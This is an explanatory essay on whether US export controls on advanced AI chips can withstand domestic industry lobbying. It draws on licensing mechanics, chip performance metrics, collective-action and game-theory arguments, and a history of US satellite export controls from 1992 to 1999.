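# Whether export controls on AI hardware can survive domestic pressure to relax them

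## What the controls cover and what it means for them to last

Export controls are laws and rules that govern what a country's companies may sell abroad, to whom and for what use. Since October 2022, American companies have generally needed a government licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. This requirement is part of a policy of hardware containment, which means denying chosen countries or companies the chips, chip-making machines and rented computing power needed for frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at any given time.

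The controls cost American firms sales, and some of those firms want them relaxed. Jensen Huang, who led the chip designer Nvidia until he stepped down in November 2026, personally lobbied President Trump to loosen the restrictions on sales to China, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). The administration loosened some restrictions in January 2026 and tightened others in November. How well such controls can withstand domestic pressure depends mostly on politics, but also on some legal and technical details, starting with why the controls apply to hardware.

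### Why hardware

Developers build AI systems from data, algorithms and compute, the computing power that trains and runs them. Anyone who obtains data or an algorithm can copy it almost for free, which isn't possible with a chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, builds on this difference. Frontier AI needs a great deal of compute (the amount used in training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade), and the machines fill large data centres that outsiders can detect. Sellers can withhold chips, regulators can count them, and few companies can make them.

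The small number of suppliers is probably the property of AI chips that matters most for export controls, because a government can deny a buyer only what the buyer can't get elsewhere. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares chips with nuclear technology, the usual model for controls of this kind. Each of the dual-use nuclear goods that supplier countries jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

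The American companies Nvidia and AMD, its smaller rival, design the chips but do not make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, including about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN board. TSMC depends on machines from a few suppliers, including ASML in the Netherlands, whose lithography machines print the finest circuit patterns, and Tokyo Electron in Japan, whose equipment coats and etches the silicon wafers. Much of the supply chain is therefore outside the United States, in places whose governments Washington has to persuade or compel.

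There are two reasons to doubt all this. One is that compute might come to matter less. Belfield acknowledges that his case assumes AI progress will keep depending on more computing power, and that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken it. The usual example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that DeepSeek trained its models on a few thousand H800s, chips that Nvidia had modified to comply with the 2022 controls, and made up for their slower connections with better engineering. This is evidence that a developer can do more with less computing power, but weaker evidence that it can do without Nvidia chips, since DeepSeek still used them.

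The other doubt concerns foreign availability, which means that a buyer can get a comparable product from a country that does not control it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the period in which so few firms make the chips is ending. It may be ending, but not very fast, judging by the figures that Del Sozzo and colleagues cite. The production capacity of Chinese firms such as Huawei was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and is forecast to fall to 2.2% in 2027.

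### How a US control works

The United States has two main export licensing systems. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other items on the US Munitions List and require its approval for exports to almost every country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover AI chips and other dual-use items, meaning products with both civilian and military uses. The EAR are more permissive, and most goods can go to most places without a licence. Whether a seller needs one depends on the product, the destination, the buyer and the use.

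Suppose an American distributor wants to sell servers containing the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, to a firm in Shanghai. The distributor first checks the Commerce Control List, where entry 3A090 covers advanced chips and entry 4A090 covers the computers that contain them. Shipping either to China requires an export licence from BIS. BIS and other agencies judge the application under a licence review policy, which states their starting point. If the policy is a presumption of denial, they are expected to refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, whereas case-by-case review carries no such expectation.

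This last setting matters a lot and is easy to overlook, because it can be loosened without changing the control list. In January 2026 BIS moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau, on conditions that include testing by an independent American laboratory. The chips stayed on the control list and exporters still needed a licence. But BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when the presumption is not against them (Federal Register, 2026).

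Other parts of the system turn on who is buying, where the goods were made, or what the buyer will do with them:

- The Entity List names foreign parties to whom exports need a licence, including exports of many goods that would otherwise need none.
- The foreign direct product rule reaches goods made abroad with US technology. Without it, a chip that TSMC made in Taiwan and shipped straight to China could fall outside American law. The rule also follows the chip into other products: as the National Law Review (2026) explains, a foreign-made chip that is subject to the EAR stays subject to them after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.
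- End-use controls require a licence when the seller has "knowledge" of a restricted use. That word covers awareness of a high probability, as the law firm Jones Day points out in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so a seller can't simply avoid asking.

BIS often combines these controls. In October 2023 it added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List with a "footnote 4" designation. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, then needed a BIS licence before they could send those entities the chips they had ordered. The Entity List identified the customers, and the foreign direct product rule extended the restriction to factories outside the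 United States.

### Who can change it

BIS can change any of the EAR provisions just described by issuing a rule. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence law to which members often attach other measures. The 2018 act exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments first, and the January 2026 rule took effect on the day it appeared. This speed helps BIS keep up with a fast-moving industry, but it also means that a control one administration writes in a few weeks can be removed just as fast by the next, or by the same one if it changes its mind.

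Congress can instead write a licence requirement or a ban into law, or move a product from one licensing system to the other, as it did when it put commercial satellites under the munitions rules in 1999. Passing a law takes majorities in both houses and normally the president's signature. Repealing it takes the same, so a statutory control is hard to remove once it is in place.

It is not always clear what BIS may do alone and what needs Congress. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access, in which a customer rents the computing power of chips in another country's data centre. The bill did not become law, but BIS issued a rule on remote access anyway in November 2026. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it is unclear whether the agency has the statutory authority for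 every part of that rule. Even if it does, a future administration could withdraw the rule without a vote in Congress.

### Measuring a chip

A control on "advanced" chips needs a definition of advanced. The American rules use total processing performance (TPP), which Del Sozzo and colleagues set out as

TPP = 2 × MAC TOPS × b

MAC TOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. The factor of 2 is there because each step is a multiplication and an addition. The last term, b, is the length of the numbers in bits. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the resulting values. The calculation excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data.

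Manufacturers' published speeds usually count the multiplication and the addition separately already, so in practice one takes the published figure and multiplies by the bit length. Nvidia's H100, in its main data-centre version, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same for both because TPP multiplies speed by bit length. The H200 has more and faster memory but the same processing speed, so its TPP is also about 15,800. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* provides an independent check by equating 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 each.

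The H20, which Nvidia designed mainly for export, manages about 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits:

148 × 16 ≈ 2,370

Entry 3A090 covers every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and a lower tier begins at 2,400 for chips above a certain performance density (TPP divided by the area of the chip). Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below 2,400, so one H200 has about as much TPP as 6.7 H20s. But TPP leaves out memory, which matters a great deal for running AI models. The January 2026 rule partly corrects for this by limiting case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

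Regulators can also add up the TPP of many chips. The November 2026 rule, for instance, requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that gives companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Dividing by the TPP of an H100 shows how much hardware that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The technology news site TechCrunch put the threshold at about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Reaching the same total would take about 5,060 H20s, but only about 215 of Nvidia's B300, the fastest chip in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, which has 3.54 times the TPP of an H200. A threshold in TPP therefore allows fewer chips as the chips improve, even if nobody amends the rule.

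### Three ways for a control to last

People who say that a control has lasted may mean one of three things. They may mean that its legal text remains in force, which anyone can check. They may mean that the government still enforces it, which shows up in refused licences, inspections and prosecutions. Or they may mean that it still denies the target what it needs. This last is the purpose of the controls and the hardest of the three to observe, because it depends on all the compute the target can get: licensed purchases, chips from domestic factories, rented capacity abroad, and diversion, the movement of lawfully exported chips to a forbidden user or place. Ansari points out that export controls rely on the ability to verify how buyers use chips after the sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but do not themselves provide that ability.

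Domestic pressure can affect whether an export control stays in force, how it is worded, and whether officials apply it. A company that fails to get a rule repealed may still benefit if officials stop applying it or if the wording leaves a profitable gap.

The AI Diffusion Rule is an extreme case of a control that remained in the regulations without being enforced. BIS published it in January 2025 to extend chip licensing to most of the world, and most of it was due to take effect on 15 May. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, the agency announced two days before that date that it would rescind the rule and tell its enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, some 18 months after its start date, and never enforced it.

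Over the same period, the older licence requirement for chip sales to China was in force and being applied, but Chinese companies could still use the restricted chips by renting time on them in other countries, NPR reports. This did not necessarily require evading the controls. Earlier BIS advice, quoted by WilmerHale, was that providing computational capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

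## What political and economic theory predicts

Domestic pressure ends an export control only if the control's opponents can overcome its supporters. That depends on who organises, whether the control is an agency rule or a statute, how quickly the target learns to do without the product, and what allied suppliers do. Political science and economics have an argument about each of these factors. Only the argument about organisation predicts steady loosening. The other three can predict either loosening or survival, depending on facts that have to come from later evidence.

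### Concentrated losses and diffuse gains

The economist Mancur Olson gave the usual explanation of how a few sellers can defeat a much larger public. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people who share an interest will not necessarily act on it. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing, so each member would rather leave the work to the others. A small group can escape this problem because one member may gain enough to pay for the whole campaign. If the campaign costs C, the group's total gain is V and one member's share of it is F, that member will pay alone when

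F × V > C

To take some invented figures, suppose that lifting a control would bring American chip sellers $5 billion in profit, 80% of it to one company, and that a serious lobbying campaign costs $10 million. The company would gain $4 billion, so it lobbies. Suppose also that the control is worth $50 to each of 130 million American households, or $6.5 billion in total. That is more than the sellers would gain from lifting it, but no household will spend $10 million to protect $50. The sellers win and the country as a whole is worse off. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, calls this kind of outcome the "exploitation of the great by the small".

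James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a teaching summary, lays out the four resulting categories. An export control imposes costs on a few and spreads its benefits across many, so it falls under "entrepreneurial politics", as does closing loopholes. Such policies usually need a champion. Relaxing the control benefits a few and spreads the costs across many, so it falls under "client politics", like federal spending on rivers and harbours. Export controls should therefore be hard to adopt and easy to relax.

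AI chips fit this argument unusually well. Belfield documented that they have only a small number of suppliers. This makes the chips practical to control, but it also means that the companies with the most to lose from controls are few, rich and able to organise easily.

The argument fails when other organised interests gain from the control. Wilson calls this case "interest group politics", in which costs and benefits are both concentrated and the outcome depends on which side is stronger. Security agencies are the obvious candidates, because they have staff assigned to threats from China and don't have to rely on volunteers. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Lind and Mastanduno (2025), quotes a former Biden official who fought "every day" to limit the controls while the Defense Department and other agencies pushed to widen them. It adds that politicians have an incentive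 to outdo one another in toughness on China. American companies that buy AI chips may also gain, because while chips are scarce, each one that Nvidia can't sell in China is available to other buyers and unavailable to Chinese competitors.

These coalitions can change quickly. *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) reports that when the Trump administration invited comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company proposed giving China access to leading American AI hardware. By that summer, Nvidia's chief executive had persuaded the president to lift a ban on H20 sales, over the protests of security experts, including officials from Trump's first term. Organised opponents of the sales still lost, so for a control to survive, those who gain from it must gain enough, and have enough access to the people deciding, to match the sellers.

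Wilson himself distrusted simple predictions of this kind. Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation* recounts that he sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test economic theories of regulation, and that he thought the main one, the "capture" theory that agencies come to serve the industries they regulate, was misguided.

### Rules and statutes

In political science, veto players are the people or bodies that must agree to a change in policy. The more they disagree, the harder policy is to change. The president is the only veto player that matters for a BIS rule. Changing a statute also requires the consent of the House and the Senate, which can override the president's veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

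Suppose chip policy runs on a scale from 0 (no controls) to 10 (a complete ban). The House wants a policy of 6, the Senate 7 and the president 3, and each prefers whatever is closest to its own position. BIS answers to the president, so an agency rule ends up at 3. Congress would prefer a stricter policy, but the president would veto it. Now suppose an earlier Congress wrote a control into law at 5. The president would like to lower it, but any reduction would move the policy further from what both chambers want, so it stays at 5. The same is true of any statute between 3 and 7, assuming Congress can't override a veto.

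Then a new president who wants 8 takes office. BIS moves the rule from 3 to 8. The statute moves much less, to between 6 and 7, because the House will not accept a policy further from 6 than the current one.

A statute protects a control from lobbying whether or not the control is wise, so it also makes a bad control hard to correct. Suppose foreign companies start selling equally good chips to everyone, and the House and the president both decide that the control has become pointless. The statute stays at 5 if the Senate still prefers it there.

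The chip controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Lind and Mastanduno point out that the act gives the president broad authority with no expiry date. Its predecessor lapsed in 2001, after which presidents used emergency powers until Congress acted. Because the 2018 act entrenches the president's discretion rather than any particular controls, the status-quo argument predicts that the controls will follow his wishes, which can change in either direction.

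Rules are probably a little harder to reverse than the scale implies, because a president who withdraws a security rule may face a political backlash. Statutes probably constrain a president a little less than it implies, since most export statutes leave officials to grant licences and bring prosecutions, and a president who dislikes one can have it enforced leniently. Congress can get round the veto by attaching a control to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), so that the president must accept the control or veto the whole defence law.

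### Substitution by the target

An export control gives the target country's manufacturers a protected market. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's best chips have to buy more from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, and the revenue pays for the development of better chips. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes an early example. After the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its American suppliers, the Chinese government began to reconsider the country's reliance on foreign chips.

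One can write the value of a control as a gap between two quantities. Let A be the computing power that the target could have if the control ended, and B the computing power it can get while the control lasts, from its own factories, smuggling and rented capacity. Then

G = A ÷ B

When G is 1 the control denies the target nothing. Suppose that G starts at 5, that A grows by 50% a year and that B grows at a yearly rate of b. After t years

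G = 5 × (1.5 ÷ (1 + b))^t

If B doubles every year (b = 1), the gap shrinks by a quarter a year and disappears in about five and a half years. If B grows only 30% a year, the gap doubles to about 10 in five years.

If the gap between US chips and those China can make itself is shrinking, the benefit of an export control is temporary. Relaxing the control does less harm to US security each year, so on this reasoning a government should keep it while it is most effective and relax it later. Chip sellers argue for relaxing it now. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that America is better off if China depends on US-designed chips than if it doesn't have them. If sales do slow the growth of China's own chip industry, the time to sell is before that industry matures. But selling now gives China chips that the control would have denied it, in return for a wider gap later, and the wider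 gap helps contain China only if Washington is prepared to cut off supplies again.

A government that expects export controls to return will protect its own chip makers even while imports are legal, so loosening the controls does little to slow those companies. The Chinese government seems to expect this. Phenomenal World reports that after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, Chinese officials told those developers not to buy Nvidia's H20 chips, and a regulator later banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether.

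When the hardware gap between the exporting country and the target country is growing, relaxing a control gives the target a larger benefit each year. Relaxing it also becomes worth more to the sellers, because the gap roughly measures how much better their product is than anything else the buyer can get. Pressure to relax a control will therefore tend to be strongest when the control holds the target back most.

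It is hard to predict which case applies. Lind and Mastanduno think the gap will shrink and the controls may even speed up Chinese innovation, because Chinese firms absorb foreign technology far better than Soviet firms did. They cite a phone Huawei released in 2023 with an advanced chip made in China. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, gives a reason to expect slower progress: technologies that need massive fixed investment are generally less vulnerable to disruption. Chipmaking is a very good example. The production forecasts in the previous section also imply a growing gap, at least in volume and until 2027.

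A control can work without stopping its target completely, since G can be well above 1 for a developer that is doing fine. One expert whom Lind and Mastanduno quote estimated that a Chinese firm could need 3,000 or more of Nvidia's export-compliant H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s. That firm still gets its model, but pays more for it. A common objection, which Phenomenal World makes, is that the controls have failed either way: if DeepSeek managed without American chips, it didn't need them, and if it smuggled them in, the controls didn't work. This objection assumes that a control is worthless unless it stops the target completely.

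### Allied suppliers and the backfill game

When a government stops its companies from selling to a target country, foreign suppliers may make those sales instead, which is called backfill. Suppose two countries, a leader and an ally, each have a company that could meet all of the target's demand. The market is worth 6 points of profit, which the two countries split equally if both sell. If neither sells, each gets 5 points of extra security. If either sells, the target has what it needs and neither country gains any security. The table gives the leader's points first, then the ally's.

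| | Ally restricts | Ally sells |
|---|---|---|
| Leader restricts | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| Leader sells | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each country does better by selling, whatever the other does. If the other restricts sales, a country gets 6 by selling and 5 by restricting. If the other sells, it gets 3 by selling and 0 by restricting. So both sell and get 3, although each would have got 5 if both had restricted.

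The leader can change this with a side payment. If it gives the ally 1.5 points for restricting, perhaps in subsidies or defence help, the ally gets 6.5 by restricting alongside the leader and only 6 by selling. The leader is left with 3.5, which is still better than 3. The leader can instead penalise the ally for selling. If sanctions take away 2 points, the ally gets 4 by selling alone and 5 by restricting alongside the leader. But penalties also hurt the leader, so the ally may doubt that the leader will impose them.

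The ally also has to believe that the leader will keep restricting. If the ally restricts and the payment of 1.5 is due either way, the leader gets 4.5 by selling and 3.5 by restricting. An ally that foresees this will sell, because if it alone restricted, it would get only the payment. Now suppose that the leader has publicly staked its reputation on the control and made its own companies give up sales first, so that it would lose 4 points by reversing course. Restricting is then the leader's better choice, whatever the ally does. The ally can rely on this, and the payment or the penalty is then enough to make it restrict too.

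The leader would achieve very little by giving up a market without also paying or penalizing the ally. The ally would still prefer a payoff of 6 to one of 5 and would take the market.

Repetition helps. If the two countries play every year, and one sale ends the cooperation for good, selling gains an ally 1 point now and loses it 2 points in every later year. If d is the weight it gives to next year's points compared with this year's, restricting pays when

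2d ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 1

or when d is at least one-third. That is not a demanding condition, but it assumes that each country can see what the other sells. It also assumes that the control has a future. If the target will soon make the product itself, there is little left to protect and each supplier has reason to sell while it can.

Domestic pressure in the country leading the export controls also affects whether its allies keep theirs. Once that country's firms win permission to sell, an ally that keeps restricting exports loses sales without gaining security.

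### Martin, Mastanduno, and Farrell and Newman

The idea that sacrifice makes promises believable comes largely from the political scientist Lisa Martin. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Martin (1992) argues that countries often join sanctions because a leading state has pressed them with threats and promises, which work when they are credible. The leading state can make them more credible by bearing heavy costs and by acting through an international institution, where backing down would embarrass it in front of more people. Martin tested this argument on 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945 and in four detailed case studies, including one on high-technology sanctions against the Soviet Union. *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* (Martin 1993) reports that, in the statistical analysis, costly measures were associated with high levels of cooperation.

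Martin acknowledges that her data contain only sanctions that some country did impose, so they leave out cases where no country took the lead. Her estimates of how many countries will join are also very imprecise, with a plausible range that always goes down to one. And a serious threat might explain both why the leader accepts high costs and why allies cooperate, in which case the costs would not cause the cooperation. Still, her example of the 1982 dispute over American sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline bears directly on domestic pressure. US firms lobbied heavily to weaken the measures, and members of Congress introduced bills to end them. Martin takes this as a sign that Congress would not have backed a trade war with the Europeans, which made the threat of one unconvincing.

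In *Economic Containment*, Michael Mastanduno puts more weight on how the leader behaves. The book studies CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated export controls against the Soviet bloc. In his account, allied cooperation depended on American leadership, which meant agreeing on a list of controlled goods that allies could accept and sticking to it at home. This was hard because American officials generally favoured broader restrictions than their allies did. A longer list requires allies to give up more, and each exception Washington grants its own firms encourages others to ask for the same.

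A sceptic could reply that Cold War conditions made good leadership easy. The Jamestown Foundation argues that the controls benefited greatly from the Soviet Union and China choosing to trade little with the West. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* adds that American leverage rested partly on allies' trust in US security guarantees. Mastanduno now largely shares these doubts. He and Lind argue in a 2025 article that today's suppliers have more trade with China to lose and, in several cases, feel less threatened by China.

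If the ally in the game values the security gain at 2 points instead of 5, a side payment must exceed 4 points to outweigh the 6 it can earn by selling alone. That would leave the leader with less than 1 point, which is worse than if both countries had sold. Side payments therefore no longer work, and the leader needs a penalty of more than 4 points.

Farrell and Newman explain where such a penalty might come from. Global networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs, because businesses prefer to connect where others already have. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"), provided it has domestic institutions able to use that authority. For chips, one such institution is the foreign direct product rule. Since nearly every chip factory uses some American tools or design software,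 the US government can threaten a foreign company without the consent of that company's government.

Their evidence comes from other industries, mainly international bank messaging and the internet, and they acknowledge limits to their argument. A chokepoint requires a concentrated network, and the oil market, for instance, is too diversified. The more a government uses a chokepoint, the more others look for ways around it. They think allies are most likely to succeed, because allies control important hubs of their own. Drezner also warns that overusing chokepoints puts a country's central position at risk. Lind and Mastanduno expect chokepoints to work best in the short term, before targets adapt and foreign firms design American technology out of their products.

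The theory also leaves out domestic politics. The companies that own the hub bear concentrated losses when their government uses it, and they have the money and the motive to persuade the government not to.

### What would count as evidence

| Argument | Signs in its favour | Signs against it |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated losses | Controls loosen where a few firms lose most, on terms close to what those firms asked for | Controls hold for years against the sellers' wishes, with no organised group on the other side |
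| Rules and statutes | Rules change when presidents or their priorities do, while statutes stay, even after they stop working | A rule survives a president who opposes it, or industry quickly gets a statute repealed |
| Substitution | China's own chips catch up under the controls, and progress slows when imports resume | The gap widens, or Chinese firms improve just as fast after loosening |
| Allied cooperation | Allies restrict when Washington does and offers payments or threatens penalties, and start selling when it relents | Allies keep restricting after American sales resume, or backfill despite credible penalties |

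Some events fit more than one row. When a president relaxes a BIS rule after a company lobbies him, the lobbying and the ease of changing a rule could each explain the decision. To separate the two explanations, one could compare how far an industry got in loosening controls set by agency rule with how far it got when a statute set them. The transfer of commercial satellites to the munitions rules in 1999 allows that comparison.

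## Satellites, 1992 to 2014: a relaxation, a scandal and a tightening that lasted

In 1992 and 1996, after lobbying by manufacturers, presidents moved American commercial satellites in two steps from the US Munitions List to the Commerce Department's looser rules for dual-use items. Congress reversed the change, and on 15 March 1999 the satellites returned to the Munitions List and became subject to ITAR again. The industry needed about fourteen years to get the law changed.

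| Period | Who licensed commercial communications satellites | What brought this about |
|---|---|---|
| Until October 1992 | State | Long-standing rules |
| 1992 to 1996 | State or Commerce, depending on the satellite | A presidential order and new rules |
| Late 1996 to March 1999 | Commerce | A presidential decision and new rules |
| March 1999 to 2014 | State | An act of Congress |
| From 2014 | Commerce for some, State for the rest | Another act, then new rules |

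### Two transfers to Commerce

American satellite makers turned to China because they needed rockets. The US launch industry struggled to meet demand after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, and in 1988 President Reagan proposed letting China launch American-built satellites. *Export Controls* (1998), Senate testimony by Congress's audit agency, GAO, describes the resulting agreement, under which China would launch nine satellites by the end of 1994 and charge about what other launch companies charged.

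After the Chinese government's crackdown on protesters in 1989, Congress banned the export of satellites for launch on Chinese rockets, but let the president waive the ban in the national interest. Presidents used this power freely. In *China*, a chronology for the Congressional Research Service, Kan (2001) counts 13 waivers covering 20 satellite projects between 1989 and 1998.

In November 1990 President Bush ordered dual-use items off the Munitions List unless their removal would endanger significant security interests. He wanted American controls to match those of CoCom, which listed communications satellites as industrial goods. An October 1992 rule gave Commerce control over exports of satellites that had none of nine militarily sensitive features, such as resistance to jamming, and left the rest with State.

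The choice of agency mattered to the companies. GAO explained that State's system puts security and foreign policy first, while Commerce must also weigh American trade. Commerce also worked to fixed deadlines and gave exporters more information about refusals. In 1993 the United States imposed sanctions on China over missile-related exports to Pakistan. While the sanctions lasted, State approved no satellites for China, but Commerce could still approve the ones it controlled.

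The industry wanted the remaining satellites moved to Commerce control too. Executives including C. Michael Armstrong, who then ran the satellite maker Hughes, lobbied in 1993 and 1994 against the sanctions and for more satellite exports to China. Supporters of Commerce control also reasonably argued that no other country treated commercial communications satellites as military exports. After an interagency study, the Secretary of State refused a full transfer in October 1995 and offered to narrow State's list instead. Commerce appealed, and President Clinton overruled the Secretary in March 1996. The new rules followed in October and November.

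Clinton's motives were mainly commercial, according to Arms Control Today's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department*, although his administration also hoped that space business would encourage China to restrain its missile exports. In return, the Defense and State Departments won some protection, because five agencies would decide satellite licences by majority vote, whereas a Commerce official normally made the first decision. The companies still got most of what they had asked for, as the theory of concentrated losses predicts.

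### Two failed launches

In January 1995 a Chinese Long March rocket exploded and destroyed Apstar-2, a Hughes satellite. In February 1996 another Long March destroyed Intelsat 708, which the American company Loral had built. Insurers wanted someone outside China to confirm what had gone wrong, so the manufacturers investigated both failures.

Long March rockets share much of their technology with China's long-range missiles, so an American engineer who explains why a rocket broke up may help its builders make a more reliable missile, even if no American part changes hands. Kan reports that the Defense Department later reviewed Hughes's 1995 investigation and concluded that the company had shown Chinese engineers how to improve their calculations of the stresses on a rocket in flight, and had pointed out serious flaws in how they modelled the forces on its nose cone. China blamed the 1996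 failure on a bad solder joint in the guidance system, and Loral chaired a committee that reviewed this explanation. The committee's report reached the Chinese before Loral had consulted State's licensing officials.

Critics blamed the violations on Clinton's decision to give Commerce control. CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free* notes that several congressional officials attributed them to the looser controls on satellites, even though they mainly concerned the rocket. The timing doesn't support the critics' explanation either. Hughes did its work between February and August 1995, before the decision. Loral's committee began in April 1996, a month after the decision but about six months before the new rules, so the old division of authority still applied.

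The partial transfer of 1992 is harder to excuse. Hughes had a Commerce licence for Apstar-2, and a single Commerce official decided that the company could send its failure report to China under that licence. The official did not consult Defense or State, although State had authority over rocket data. The rules for the 1996 transfer, which Congress later reversed, made the controls clearer on this point by specifying that a failure investigation needed a separate licence from State.

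How much China gained is disputed. At least three classified studies reportedly found harm to national security, while CIA analysts at the time found no proliferation concerns. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said any transfers had improved China's missiles "only incrementally". In 1999, the Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that China had built American technology into the long-range missiles it had deployed, and thought help from other foreign sources probably mattered more. But it also concluded that the information would let China improve its present and future missiles. American advice may have contributed to the Long March rockets' more than 20 successful launches in a row after October 1996, though the streak alone doesn't prove that it did.

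Both companies denied breaking the law, and the cases ended in settlements. The Space Review's *A short history of export control policy* records that Loral agreed in 2002 to pay $20 million and that Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed in 2003 to pay $32 million.

### GAO's review of 43 launches

The best evidence on how the controls worked in practice is GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), which went through the licences for 43 launch campaigns in China, Russia and Ukraine between 1989 and February 1999. A campaign covers the technical meetings before a launch as well as the launch itself. GAO looked for five safeguards:

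- limits on the technical data that the company could share
- restrictions on foreign staff's access to the satellite
- a duty to comply with the safeguards agreement between the two governments
- a written plan for protecting technology
- Defense Department monitors, paid for by the exporter

The licences for 35 campaigns required all five. Commerce had issued the licences for the other eight, seven in China and one in Russia, and those licences required only the first two.

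The gap had partly bureaucratic causes. Commerce thought making exporters pay for monitors amounted to a licence fee, which its governing law prohibited. Defense had no budget for monitoring, so it generally sent no monitors unless someone else paid. Defense and State saw the eight applications and did not object because they assumed the companies would also need a State licence containing the missing conditions, but the companies never applied for one.

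GAO's table of these licences also gives some reason to doubt the case against the 1996 transfer. Commerce issued all eight between February 1994 and February 1996, when it shared control with State. From 1997, with Commerce in charge of the satellites, every campaign had all five safeguards. GAO blamed many of the problems it found on confusion over who was responsible for what, and it expected the return to State to reduce that confusion. Leaving Commerce in charge, with the stricter conditions it had by then adopted, might also have reduced it.

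GAO also found possible violations or monitoring problems in 14 campaigns. Companies had transferred sensitive technology in at least three, and two of those, the Hughes and Loral cases, raised national security concerns. The 14 include cases that were still under investigation, some of which may not have been confirmed. But Defense officials said they did not know whether companies had also transferred technology at meetings that no monitor attended.

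### Congress takes satellites back

In April 1998 the *New York Times* revealed that the Justice Department was investigating Loral and Hughes. The story was worse for the White House because Clinton had issued a waiver for another Loral satellite, Chinasat-8, that February, despite the Justice Department's warning that this could damage a prosecution. Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, had also been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996. An internal Justice Department memo, which became public only in 2000, reportedly found no evidence that he had corruptly influenced the president.

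Within weeks, on 20 May, the House voted 364 to 54 to ban satellite exports to China and 414 to 7 to keep Americans out of investigations into failed Chinese launches. In June it voted 409 to 10 to set up a select committee under the Republican Christopher Cox. Republicans controlled Congress and had an obvious interest in embarrassing a Democratic president, but the margins were so large that most Democrats must have voted with them.

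House and Senate negotiators dropped the ban on exports to China and kept the transfer to the State Department. Clinton's national security adviser reportedly urged a veto, but that would have meant rejecting the whole defence bill. Clinton signed it on 17 October 1998 while objecting to the satellite provisions.

Section 1513 of *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999* moved all satellites and related items from the Commerce list to the Munitions List. Section 1514 required the Defense Department to monitor every aspect of a foreign launch at the exporter's expense, and put investigations of launch failures under State Department licensing. Another section required the president to certify, before any missile technology went to China, that the export would not measurably improve Chinese missiles or rockets.

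The White House then looked for a way to soften the law. According to Kan, it drafted an executive order that would have kept a role for Commerce, perhaps including a right to appeal against State's decisions. The chairmen of several congressional committees wrote to warn Clinton against contravening the act. State's plan of January 1999 let Commerce comment on licences but not block them, and State said that no new order was needed. Scrutiny from the members who wrote the law made lenient enforcement difficult.

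The law came before the Cox Report, which the committee approved in classified form in December 1998 and released in declassified form in May 1999. The report concluded that Hughes and Loral had illegally given China information that made its rockets more reliable and might help with future missiles. This finding strengthened the case for keeping the law. In June 1999 the House voted 428 to 0 for an amendment by Cox that adopted 21 of the committee's 38 recommendations in whole or in part.

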